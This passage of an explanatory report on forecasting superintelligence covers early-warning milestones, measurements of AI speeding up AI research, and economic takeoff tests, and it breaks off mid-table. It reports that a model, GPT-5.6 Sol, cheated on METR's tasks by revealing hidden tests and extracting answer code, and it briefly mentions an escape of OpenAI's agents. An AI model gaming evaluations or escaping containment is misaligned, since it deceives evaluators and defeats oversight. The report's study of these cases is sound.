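A prospective trial that randomly assigned patients to an AI or a human doctor and recorded their outcomes would be much better evidence. A trial covering one disease would not be enough for Etzioni, since he wanted competence across a wide range of tasks. Most experiments with conversational systems have used written cases or actors playing patients, or had the AI advise a doctor who made the final decision. These experiments can show that AI is useful in medicine, but not that it could do the doctor's job.

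No trial appears to have compared AI and human doctors across the range of ordinary practice, so this milestone is unmet. Someone who considers diagnosis the main part of medicine might call it partly met.

Most countries allow only licensed people to practise medicine, so an AI system might become good enough to practise independently years before the law allowed it to. Anyone relying on the first independent AI doctor as a warning sign would then get the warning late.

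### A conversation on a rich topic

The best language models could already handle most sentences like the one Etzioni tried on Alexa, so only the harder part of his last canary remained, which was a substantive dialogue on a rich topic.

He gave no pass mark, so any date for when the milestone was met is a judgement. In October 2020 he said that GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, could not understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does. ChatGPT made long conversations with a machine common at the end of 2022, and OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Early 2023 seems a reasonable date, about three years after the article. By 2025 language models were winning gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad, so they could probably discuss at least some topics in depth.

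Etzioni could still object that fluent conversation does not show understanding. In the interview, he compared the excitement about GPT-3 with the reaction to the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that proved theorems in logic and led people to think human-level intelligence must be near. He also said he would begin a serious Turing test with the full SAT, including the essays, because a program could too easily fool him with small talk about films and the weather.

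But the canary as he wrote it required dialogue, and he chose it because it was easier than the full test, so it seems fair to count it as met. Requiring understanding would also make it nearly impossible to tell whether the canary had been met, since people who talk to the same machine disagree about what it understands.

GeekWire reports that in 2026 he described AI agents as power tools, "but still tools working on our behalf", and disagreed with Suleyman's claim that AI was becoming a new digital species. He said an agent might save him an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one, and that "we haven't achieved artificial reliability". GeekWire's account does not mention the canaries, so it is unclear whether he thinks AI has reached any of those milestones.

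| Canary | Verdict in late 2026 | Approximate date | Who might disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting its own learning problems | Partly met | 2026 | Etzioni, because people still choose the goals |
| Human-level driving | Partly met | From 2020, in chosen areas | People who judge only by injuries per mile |
| AI doctors | Unmet | None | People who equate medicine with diagnosis |
| Substantive dialogue | Met | Early 2023 | People who require understanding |

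### The dispute about "ample time"

Etzioni and Kokotajlo disagreed about what work was needed as well as how much time a warning would leave for it. Etzioni had in mind a fairly small job, off-switches and red lines, which he thought could wait until a canary fell. Kokotajlo thought it naive to expect these to be enough. He had in mind a research problem that might take many years. If it took ten, even five years' warning would be too short, so he could have accepted a generous estimate of the warning time and still wanted to begin at once.

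Etzioni also argued that preparing for a very unlikely disaster just because it would be terrible resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should act as if God exists because the punishment for being wrong would be infinite. Kokotajlo replied that the probability was not tiny. He thought it was much higher than the chance of a car accident on any given day, which is enough for people to wear seat belts. Writing as COVID-19 began to spread, he compared Etzioni's advice to refusing to fund disease control until an epidemic had begun. A commenter added that some information is useful only if it comes early, such as which lines of AI research are likely to lead to systems that people can use safely.

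If early 2023 is the right date, the dialogue milestone was reached more than three years ago. In September 2026 Kokotajlo, who by then led the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote that AI companies "can't even align or control their AIs today", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. He has been part of this dispute from the beginning, so his judgment is not independent. The escape of OpenAI's agents that July is better evidence that containing current systems is still an unsolved problem.

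Chen and colleagues' results give Etzioni some support. Their agents reduced ten well-defined kinds of bad behaviour within days, at a cost of about $4 an hour for each agent. If AI can do much of the safety work, it might take less time than Kokotajlo expected. But the agents could only work on failures for which people already had a test, and there may be no test for the dangers that worry Kokotajlo most.

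CBS News reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that superintelligence could emerge within one to ten years. Counting from early 2023, the whole interval would then be about four and a half to thirteen and a half years. Thirteen and a half years would be ample time for almost anything Etzioni had in mind, while four and a half would be enough to design an off-switch but probably not to solve a research problem that was still open in 2026.

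### Choosing milestones from a map

Etzioni gave reasons for each of his canaries, but no general method for finding them. Cremer and Whittlestone, who worked at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge, started from the idea that abilities tend to arrive in sequence and that some of them unlock many others. For example, the training methods behind deep learning led to unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. Their method has three steps:

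1. Choose the event to warn of, and ask experts from many fields for milestones on the way to it.
2. Have the experts draw an arrow from milestone A to milestone B wherever progress on A would allow further progress on B.
3. Pick as canaries the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and any bottleneck, which is a milestone that blocks the only route to something important.

Experts should answer only questions they are qualified to answer. A machine-learning researcher has no special knowledge of the route to human-level AI, but she knows the limits of the methods she uses every day. A psychologist can say which human abilities machines lack. The organisers can then turn each limitation into a milestone.

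In their appendix, Cremer and Whittlestone explain one small part of a map, which is enough to show how the method works:

| Milestone | What it directly enables | Outgoing arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Compact representations of data | Flexible memory | 1 |
| Flexible memory | Reinterpreting old data, using data that keeps changing, learning continually, planning when rewards come late, reasoning by analogy | 5 |

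A system needs compact representations for flexible memory because it can't efficiently store everything it sees in full detail. It needs flexible memory to plan when rewards come late because it has to remember which actions eventually led to them. The other arrows have similar explanations.

Flexible memory becomes a canary because it has the most outgoing arrows. But compact representations are a bottleneck on this small map, because nothing else leads to flexible memory, and through it they lead to all six of the other milestones. Counting arrows and looking for bottlenecks can therefore pick out different milestones.

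The choice of milestone affects how much warning people get. Suppose, for illustration, that compact representations arrive in 2030, flexible memory in 2034 and the remaining five abilities in 2035. Flexible memory would then give one year's warning, and compact representations would give five. The map has no dates, so it cannot show which milestone is more useful. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that a canary could fall and lead to very rapid progress, and they suggest that later maps should include timescales.

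They would also rather monitor too many milestones than too few, because missing an important change would be worse than spending a little too much on monitoring. This is sensible when choosing what to monitor, but it would be a poor rule for deciding when to raise an alarm, since a low threshold produces many false alarms.

### The trial with 25 experts

Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as AI that matches an average adult on the main mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. They used interviews in which 25 experts in fields such as computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience had described what was stopping existing machine-learning methods from reaching that level.

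The trial left out a crucial part of the method. The experts supplied the obstacles, but they did not draw the map. Cremer and Whittlestone drew it by themselves and called it "far from definitive". The choice of canaries therefore still depended on intuition, although two people had written theirs down in a form that others could criticise. They picked three candidates:

- Representations that allow variable-binding, meaning that a system can form separate, abstract concepts and put different things in the same role. A person who understands "Anna paid Ben" also understands "Ben paid Anna".
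- Flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, find it again and revise it.
- Positing unobservables, the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

None of these milestones came with a test, so nobody could say with confidence whether machines have met them. The evidence differs for each.

On the map, variable-binding supports grammar and mathematical reasoning. Language models write grammatically and won gold at the mathematics Olympiad in 2025. Either they have some form of variable-binding, or the map is wrong to treat it as a requirement for these abilities. Good results in grammar and mathematics can't show which is true, because the milestone describes how a system represents information internally.

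The models themselves do not seem to have met the flexible memory milestone. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories in the assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues. Yet the agents in Chen and colleagues' study worked for up to two days, starting a fresh session for each attempt, by keeping a file of what they had tried and how well it had scored. They also shared a forum, and in a single test without the forum, their result fell from 23.3% of the possible improvement to 17.1%. Notes outside the model evidently served some of the functions that Cremer and Whittlestone expected of memory inside it.

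A supporter of the map could count the model and its notes together as one system with flexible memory, since Cremer and Whittlestone's definition allows for a collection of AI systems. A critic could agree about what the agents did but say that engineers had found a way around the milestone without reaching it.

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing whether a system can posit unobservables, because the player has to infer the goal of each interactive world. GPT-6 Astra's results on it suggest substantial progress. But a hidden goal in a simple game is much easier to infer than a person's intentions, and the test's designers did not build it to check this milestone.

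### What the outcomes say about the two approaches

Etzioni's canaries were easier to check than Cremer and Whittlestone's, because people can see whether a taxi has a driver or whether a chatbot can discuss a difficult subject, even if they argue about the exact threshold. Cremer and Whittlestone's are closer to explanations of intelligence, so confirming one would require an agreed theory of what happens inside a model.

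Etzioni, on the other hand, gave no reason to expect one canary to fall before another, though he thought the first on his list was nowhere near falling and that driving was further away than its promoters claimed. The one that has clearly fallen is the conversation with Alexa, which he listed last. Nobody could use its fall to predict what would come next, because he had not said how the four abilities were related.

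Whether a map predicts the order of milestones depends on what its arrows mean. If an arrow from A to B means that A is necessary for B, then B arriving first would refute that claim. Cremer and Whittlestone allow this stronger meaning, but require only that progress on A should allow further progress on B. This weaker claim is almost impossible to refute, because even if B arrives first, a defender can say that progress on A would have brought it sooner.

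Their other illustration, about election manipulation, shows that an obstacle can disappear without the expected event following soon. They assumed that clumsy language was holding back fake social media accounts. Language models have since become fluent. But Etzioni, who ran an organisation that built tools for detecting deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound and video) before the 2024 elections, told GeekWire that deepfakes had not significantly changed the results. This is only a rough check, because fake videos and chatting accounts are different tools. He also expects future campaigns to use thousands of AI agents, so the delay may turn out to be short.

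The outcomes are too few, and too open to dispute, to show that either approach is more accurate. Neither list had a canary about training ever larger models to predict text, the method that improved grammar, conversation, mathematics and programming within a few years. GPT-2 had already given a hint of this in 2019. Cremer and Whittlestone's approach could have included the method, since they allow new algorithms to count as canaries as well as new abilities. But the 25 experts had described what existing methods could not do, and a list of limitations is unlikely to include a method that is about to overcome several of them at once.

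## Can we measure how far AI has taken over AI research?

An intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up AI research, so AI's role in that research is more directly tied to an explosion than its skill at driving, medicine or chess. Good's chain of machines designing better machines cannot start until machines do much of the designing, whereas a robot could learn to work in a stranger's kitchen long before or long after superintelligence.

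Superintelligence might still come without an intelligence explosion, through steady work by human researchers. AI's share of the research would then give little warning, but progress would probably be slow enough for other indicators to show that superintelligence was approaching.

It is hard to measure how far AI has taken over AI research. The research goes on inside a few companies, and much of what they can easily count, such as lines of code or hours saved, is only loosely related to how fast their models improve.

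### When a speed-up feeds itself

AI can help with research without setting off an explosion. In the growth model that Chan and colleagues, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published in September 2026, progress accelerates only if the ratio $r$ exceeds 1. This means that each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Software efficiency doubles when developers can train an equally able model with half the computing power.

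If $r$ is below 1 because ideas are getting harder to find, AI would still improve itself, but each doubling would take longer than the last, even when AI does all the research. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, each takes $2^{0.2}$, or about 1.15, times as long as the one before.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate $r$ by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and the computing power for experiments:

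$$r \approx \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3} = 1$$

That is exactly on the borderline. The estimates that Chan and colleagues use are higher but also uncertain.

Cunningham and colleagues also drop the assumption that AI already does all the research. Progress then sustains its own acceleration if

$$r \times 6.5 \times s > 1$$

Here 6.5 is the number of points a model gains on Epoch's Capabilities Index when efficiency rises by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7), and $s$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point. With $r = 1$, $s$ must be above 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by more than 15%.

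The best available guess is lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave engineers little or no clear benefit when it came out in February 2025. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gives

$$s \approx \frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining. They think the engineers very likely exaggerated, which would make $s$ even lower, but they also think $s$ has been rising.

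Their conclusion depends as much on $r$, which studies of past progress estimate differently, as on the survey. If $r$ were 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues use, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 8%, and the survey's answer of 9% would exceed it.

Limited computing power could also slow the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Even if AI researchers thought of ten times as many experiments, they would still have to wait for chips to run them. Some improvements also give their full benefit only in larger training runs, so good ideas could accumulate unused until a company buys more hardware.

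### METR's time horizons

The best-known outside measure of progress towards automated research comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR measures the length of task a model can complete:

1. Skilled people do each task, and METR records how long they take. There are more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day or so.
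2. The model attempts the same tasks, several times each.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's probability of success to the time people needed.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the curve passes through 50%.

If $t$ is the time a person needs and $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

where $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains, comes from the same curve. With $b = 1$, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one. A model with a twelve-hour horizon would then succeed four times out of five only on tasks that take a person three hours or less.

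As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, the hours in a twelve-hour horizon are human working time, not the model's running time, which may be only minutes.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
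| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first three values come from METR's January 2026 post *Time Horizon 1.1*. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In the January data, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates, including one in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), are closer to four months. A horizon that doubles every 89 days grows about seventeenfold in a year, compared with eightfold if it doubles every four months.

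METR's time horizon was an excellent indicator because it is expressed in hours of human work, which people who have never heard of a benchmark can understand, and because it has no maximum score. But METR can only measure horizons up to about the length of its longest tasks, and by spring 2026 the best models had reached that limit.

GPT-5.6 Sol showed how badly the measurement can fail. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and it detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In some attempts Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another task it extracted source code containing the expected answer. In its June report, METR (2026) gave three results:

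| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The results differ so much because few tasks are long enough to be informative. A January update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. If a model appears to succeed at nearly all of them, the data no longer show where its success rate drops, so the estimate from the fitted curve is a guess. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks.

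METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, basing this instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. To time a month-long task, METR has to pay a skilled person, and preferably several, for a month. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow from 16 hours to a working month of about 165 hours in roughly thirteen months, so the test's designers have little time to prepare each new set of tasks.

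There is also no agreed time horizon at which AI could take over research. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project stopped relying mainly on time horizons for its forecasts, partly because it was unsure whether any finite horizon would mean that coding was fully automated.

### What the companies count

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up its own development, and that direct evidence has to come from inside AI companies. That is correct, but it leaves everyone else dependent on what the companies choose to measure.

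Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Each engineer also merged about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Neither figure measures progress, because a model may write fifty lines where a person would have written ten, and the code may be for internal tools that nobody would have built by hand.

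Anthropic measured AI's role in AI research more directly in a September post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how far each piece of work was automated, so the figure would be too high if those models overrate other models' contributions.

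The percentage can also rise without people handing any work over to AI. Suppose a company has 100 research tasks and AI leads one of them. Small experiments then become so easy to run that staff start 34 more and let AI lead them all. AI now leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%, but people still lead the same 99 tasks.

OpenAI's main claim, made in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), is that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI says it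 is making strong progress.

OpenAI has also reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally grew a hundredfold in six months. This kind of measure is useful because chips are scarce and a company has little reason to waste them. But OpenAI did not publish the starting share. It must have been 1% or less, so the share might have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 1% to 100%.

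Surveys of staff give the largest numbers. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in the spring, and by October users of its best internal model reported a gain of about twelvefold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and thought the results provided little evidence, because of the small sample, the wording of the questions and people's poor record at judging how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an influential 2025 experiment in which AI made experienced programmers slower.

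A company could have reasons to overstate or understate these figures. A large speed-up impresses investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in late 2026. But it could also trigger stricter obligations under the company's own safety policy.

### Why a large share can mean a small speed-up

Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster component will help, explains why AI can do most of a job without making the whole job much faster. If a share $f$ of the work becomes $k$ times faster and the rest stays the same, then

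$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

Suppose that AI makes half of the work ten times faster:

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/10} \approx 1.8$$

When AI speeds up part of the work, the rest soon takes up most of the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has happened at Anthropic, where Claude writes code so quickly that human review now causes the delay.

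By the formula, even if the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time, the whole would go only $1/0.74$, or about 1.35, times as fast, unless AI also helped with the other 74%. The formula also makes the twelvefold gain in the October polls look less impossible. If staff work takes up half of the time needed to improve a model, and waiting for experiments and training runs takes up the rest, making the staff twelve times faster gives an overall speed-up of about 1.85. The half is only an assumption, but the example shows that a company's staff could truthfully report enormous gains while its models improve less than twice as fast as before.

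The law also implies that the last few tasks matter most. If AI does 80% of the work instantly, the overall speed-up is fivefold. At 90% it is tenfold, and at 99% it is a hundredfold. A forecaster who has watched the share climb steadily from 80% to 90% may not expect the next nine points to increase the speed-up so much.

Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work is fixed, so it can underestimate the speed-up from AI. If programming takes almost no time, researchers will choose projects that need a lot of programming and little other work. The law can also overestimate how long a speed-up will last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of model training until no further improvement is possible. If a chip program runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum efficiency, no researcher, human or artificial, can do more than double its speed.

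They add that AI may first accelerate work whose results a computer can easily check, such as optimising code, while broader abilities improve more slowly. This fits the experiments in the last section, where research agents did well when they had a score to raise and badly when they had to judge their own results. If so, the measured speed-up would be real, but superintelligence, which has to be broad, could still be some way off.

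### The twofold yardstick

The best way to avoid these problems is to measure how fast the models improve, regardless of who does the work. Anthropic compares its own acceleration with a factor of two, which would mean making two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under twofold and added that the company might plausibly have passed that mark. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, which "below twofold" describes accurately but not very helpfully.

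Outsiders could reasonably doubt that there was any acceleration. In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam published an essay titled *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, citing OpenAI's tests on real research tasks, where he read the scores as flat. Epoch's index partly supported his view, because the trend in its best score did not steepen in 2026.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most important evidence against that view. METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on staffing, computing power and the scores of unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free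 use of its models for the work.

Using Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Given other uncertainties, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

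Unreleased models explain part of the disagreement with Naam. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in spring 2026 and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in its document for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. If the newest models show the acceleration most clearly, the public will see it only after a delay.

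But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR offers two explanations for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier results may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports two more of METR's doubts, that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period.

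Outsiders cannot settle these doubts because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR believes that the public August report understated the acceleration.

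Even a true twofold acceleration would not prove that an explosion had begun. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue if inputs such as staff, budget and chips stopped growing, and at Anthropic all three were growing. AI could also make research 1.7 times as fast once, without causing any further acceleration. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

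Still, this is much stronger evidence than the share of code written by AI or a staff poll, because METR's researchers saw internal data and could publish a conclusion that embarrassed their host. Comparing their estimate with the public trend would be a poor test of it, since that trend leaves out the models that matter most.

### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, divides progress toward superintelligence into milestones. Most of them describe what a company would choose to do, so they don't require measuring AI's share of the research.

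| Milestone | Definition | Forecast before METR's assessment | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median in April) | By the end of 2027, if the next milestone arrives on time |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers without AI | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo in August) | Probably during 2027 |
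| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI beats top human experts at virtually all mental tasks | Later than the researcher | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks | One to ten years away (September) | About a year away in a simple model that assumes an explosion driven by software |

The group's August method for the first milestone is simple enough to check by hand. Let uplift be the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The time remaining was then

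$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which leads to about May 2028. Kokotajlo regarded 1.04 as something like a lower bound for the uplift in August. Starting from there, the same formula gives 44 months and a date in 2030. Two years of the forecast therefore depend on a number that nobody has measured well.

In November the group moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's report to mean that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. The arithmetic agrees, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, for a total of 1.72. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026.

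They then estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste (the ability to choose promising experiments) gave the second half of 2027. Extending Anthropic's automation levels gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched the 1.7 speed-up, the median was February 2027. The median was later when they also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

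The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them use METR's estimate, Anthropic's index or reports by Anthropic's staff. If the true acceleration is 1.3, several of the forecasts will be wrong together. When a model gave a result less than a 4% chance, the model may have been wrong, but the result may be too, especially when METR itself calls it highly uncertain.

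Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He thinks people who had listened to the companies should have shortened their forecasts months earlier.

A few newer signs exist, but none of them are measurements. According to *2027*, in therandomarchivist's personal newsletter, OpenAI classified the model it released in November as having "High" capability for AI self-improvement, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October that AI was already helping the company train and release models faster. A company's classification of its own model is a reason to ask for data, but it can't replace that data.

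### The measurement most worth having

Cunningham and colleagues call the product of $r$, 6.5 and $s$ arguably the most important quantity to estimate and track. The least known of the three factors is $s$, the increase in research effort from a slightly better model. The present estimate of 9% is based on engineers' self-reports to their employer.

A company could run a randomised trial to measure how far AI has taken over its research, rather than rely on researchers' estimates of their own productivity. It would give some research teams its newest model and others an older one, allow every team the same computing power, and compare how much each team improved the efficiency of training.

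The size of the trial depends on which models it compares. A common rule of thumb for the number of teams in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is how much results vary between teams and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. Say that $\sigma$ is 0.5, and that the company wants to tell an $s$ of 0.09 from one of 0.15. With models one index point apart, $\delta$ is 0.06 and the trial needs about 1,100 teams in each group, which no company has. With models five points apart, $\delta$ is 0.30 and 44 are enough. Even that is expensive, but a company could assign models to individual research projects instead of whole teams.

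Only the leading AI companies could run such a trial, since nobody else has the unreleased models, the researchers and the chips. An outside body such as METR should design it and report the result, because the company has too much at stake. McCandlish's reason for redacting evidence would apply less here, since competitors could learn very little from a single percentage about how to train a better model.

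The company would need to repeat the trial with each major model because $s$ appears to be rising. Successive results such as 9%, 11% and 13% would give some warning before the loop could sustain itself, even if the company's headline shares of code and research had stopped changing.

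## Would economic data show the approach of superintelligence?

Governments publish figures on output, wages and prices whether or not AI companies cooperate, and bond traders set interest rates every working day. Forecasters can use these figures without trusting a company's account of its own progress. But the figures won't reflect AI until it has changed the economy, or at least investors' expectations.

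### Four years or one

A takeoff is the transition from AI having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, notes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are usually vague.

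In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff that economists could check. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one.

At an annual growth rate $g$, output doubles in

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. Growth of 3% gives about 23 years. A four-year doubling needs $2^{1/4}-1$, or about 19% a year, and an eight-year doubling needs about 9%.

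The world economy has never come close to doubling in four years. *Hyperbolic growth* estimates that the fastest doubling so far took about 15 years and ended in 1975, or less than 5% growth a year. A four-year doubling would therefore hardly ever be a false alarm, but the warning might come very late.

A reply to the LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example that shows how late. Suppose that AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. With human output fixed at 1, the figures are:

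| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Output first doubles within a year in year 5. It nearly doubles over the previous four years, and ordinary growth in human output would complete that doubling. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, but the four-year doubling finishes just as the one-year doubling begins. Anyone following annual growth would have noticed something by year 2 or 3, so there is no reason to wait for the four-year doubling to finish.

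If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, total output would first double within a year when AI output rose from 12.5% to 125% of human output. AI would have added about 11% to total output the year before, and 1% the year before that. Before then, output would not have doubled over any four-year period, and only one year's statistics would have looked very strange.

### Why Yudkowsky expected no such warning

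Christiano expected the slower version because he thought a slightly weaker AI would come before the first superintelligence and would already be extremely valuable. Yudkowsky disagreed, in comments on Christiano's essay and in their later conversation in 2021. He thought AI's abilities might jump, leaving little time for the slightly weaker AI to matter. He also thought institutions would be too slow and obstructive for weaker systems to transform the economy. An AI that can design a cheap house, for example, still needs someone to grant planning permission. He therefore expected AI to destroy the world, or someone to take a decisive step to prevent that, before output had doubled within a four-year period.

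Even if Christiano is right about the technology, there might be no four-year doubling if Yudkowsky is right about the institutions. Standard measures of output could also hide a very uneven change. Suppose AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the other half unchanged. The same money then buys about 1.8 times as much, by the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. If the first half became ten thousand times cheaper, the figure would rise only to 2.0.

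### Nordhaus's tests

A four-year doubling of economic output would show that growth had already exploded. The Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus looked for earlier signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He used "Singularity" for a boundary after which growth accelerates sharply, as improvements in computing and AI spread through the economy. He thought the key question was how easily information can replace conventional inputs such as labour.

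Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. In the simulation described in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, a post by Robin Hanson, the elasticity is 1.25, the amount of labour is constant, and technology makes capital 10% more effective each year. With a standard production function, the ratio of capital income to labour income then varies with the effective amount of capital raised to the power

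$$\frac{1.25-1}{1.25} = 0.2$$

Each doubling of effective capital multiplies the ratio of capital's income to labor's by $2^{0.2}$, or about 1.15, so a 30% share of income for capital becomes 33%. Growth speeds up even though innovation does not, because the fastest-growing input accounts for more and more of production. With an elasticity below 1, the exponent would be negative, and better machines would lower capital's share.

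Nordhaus compared six predictions of the theory with American data. Four of them were:

| Measure | Prediction if a singularity is approaching | What he found |
|---|---|---|
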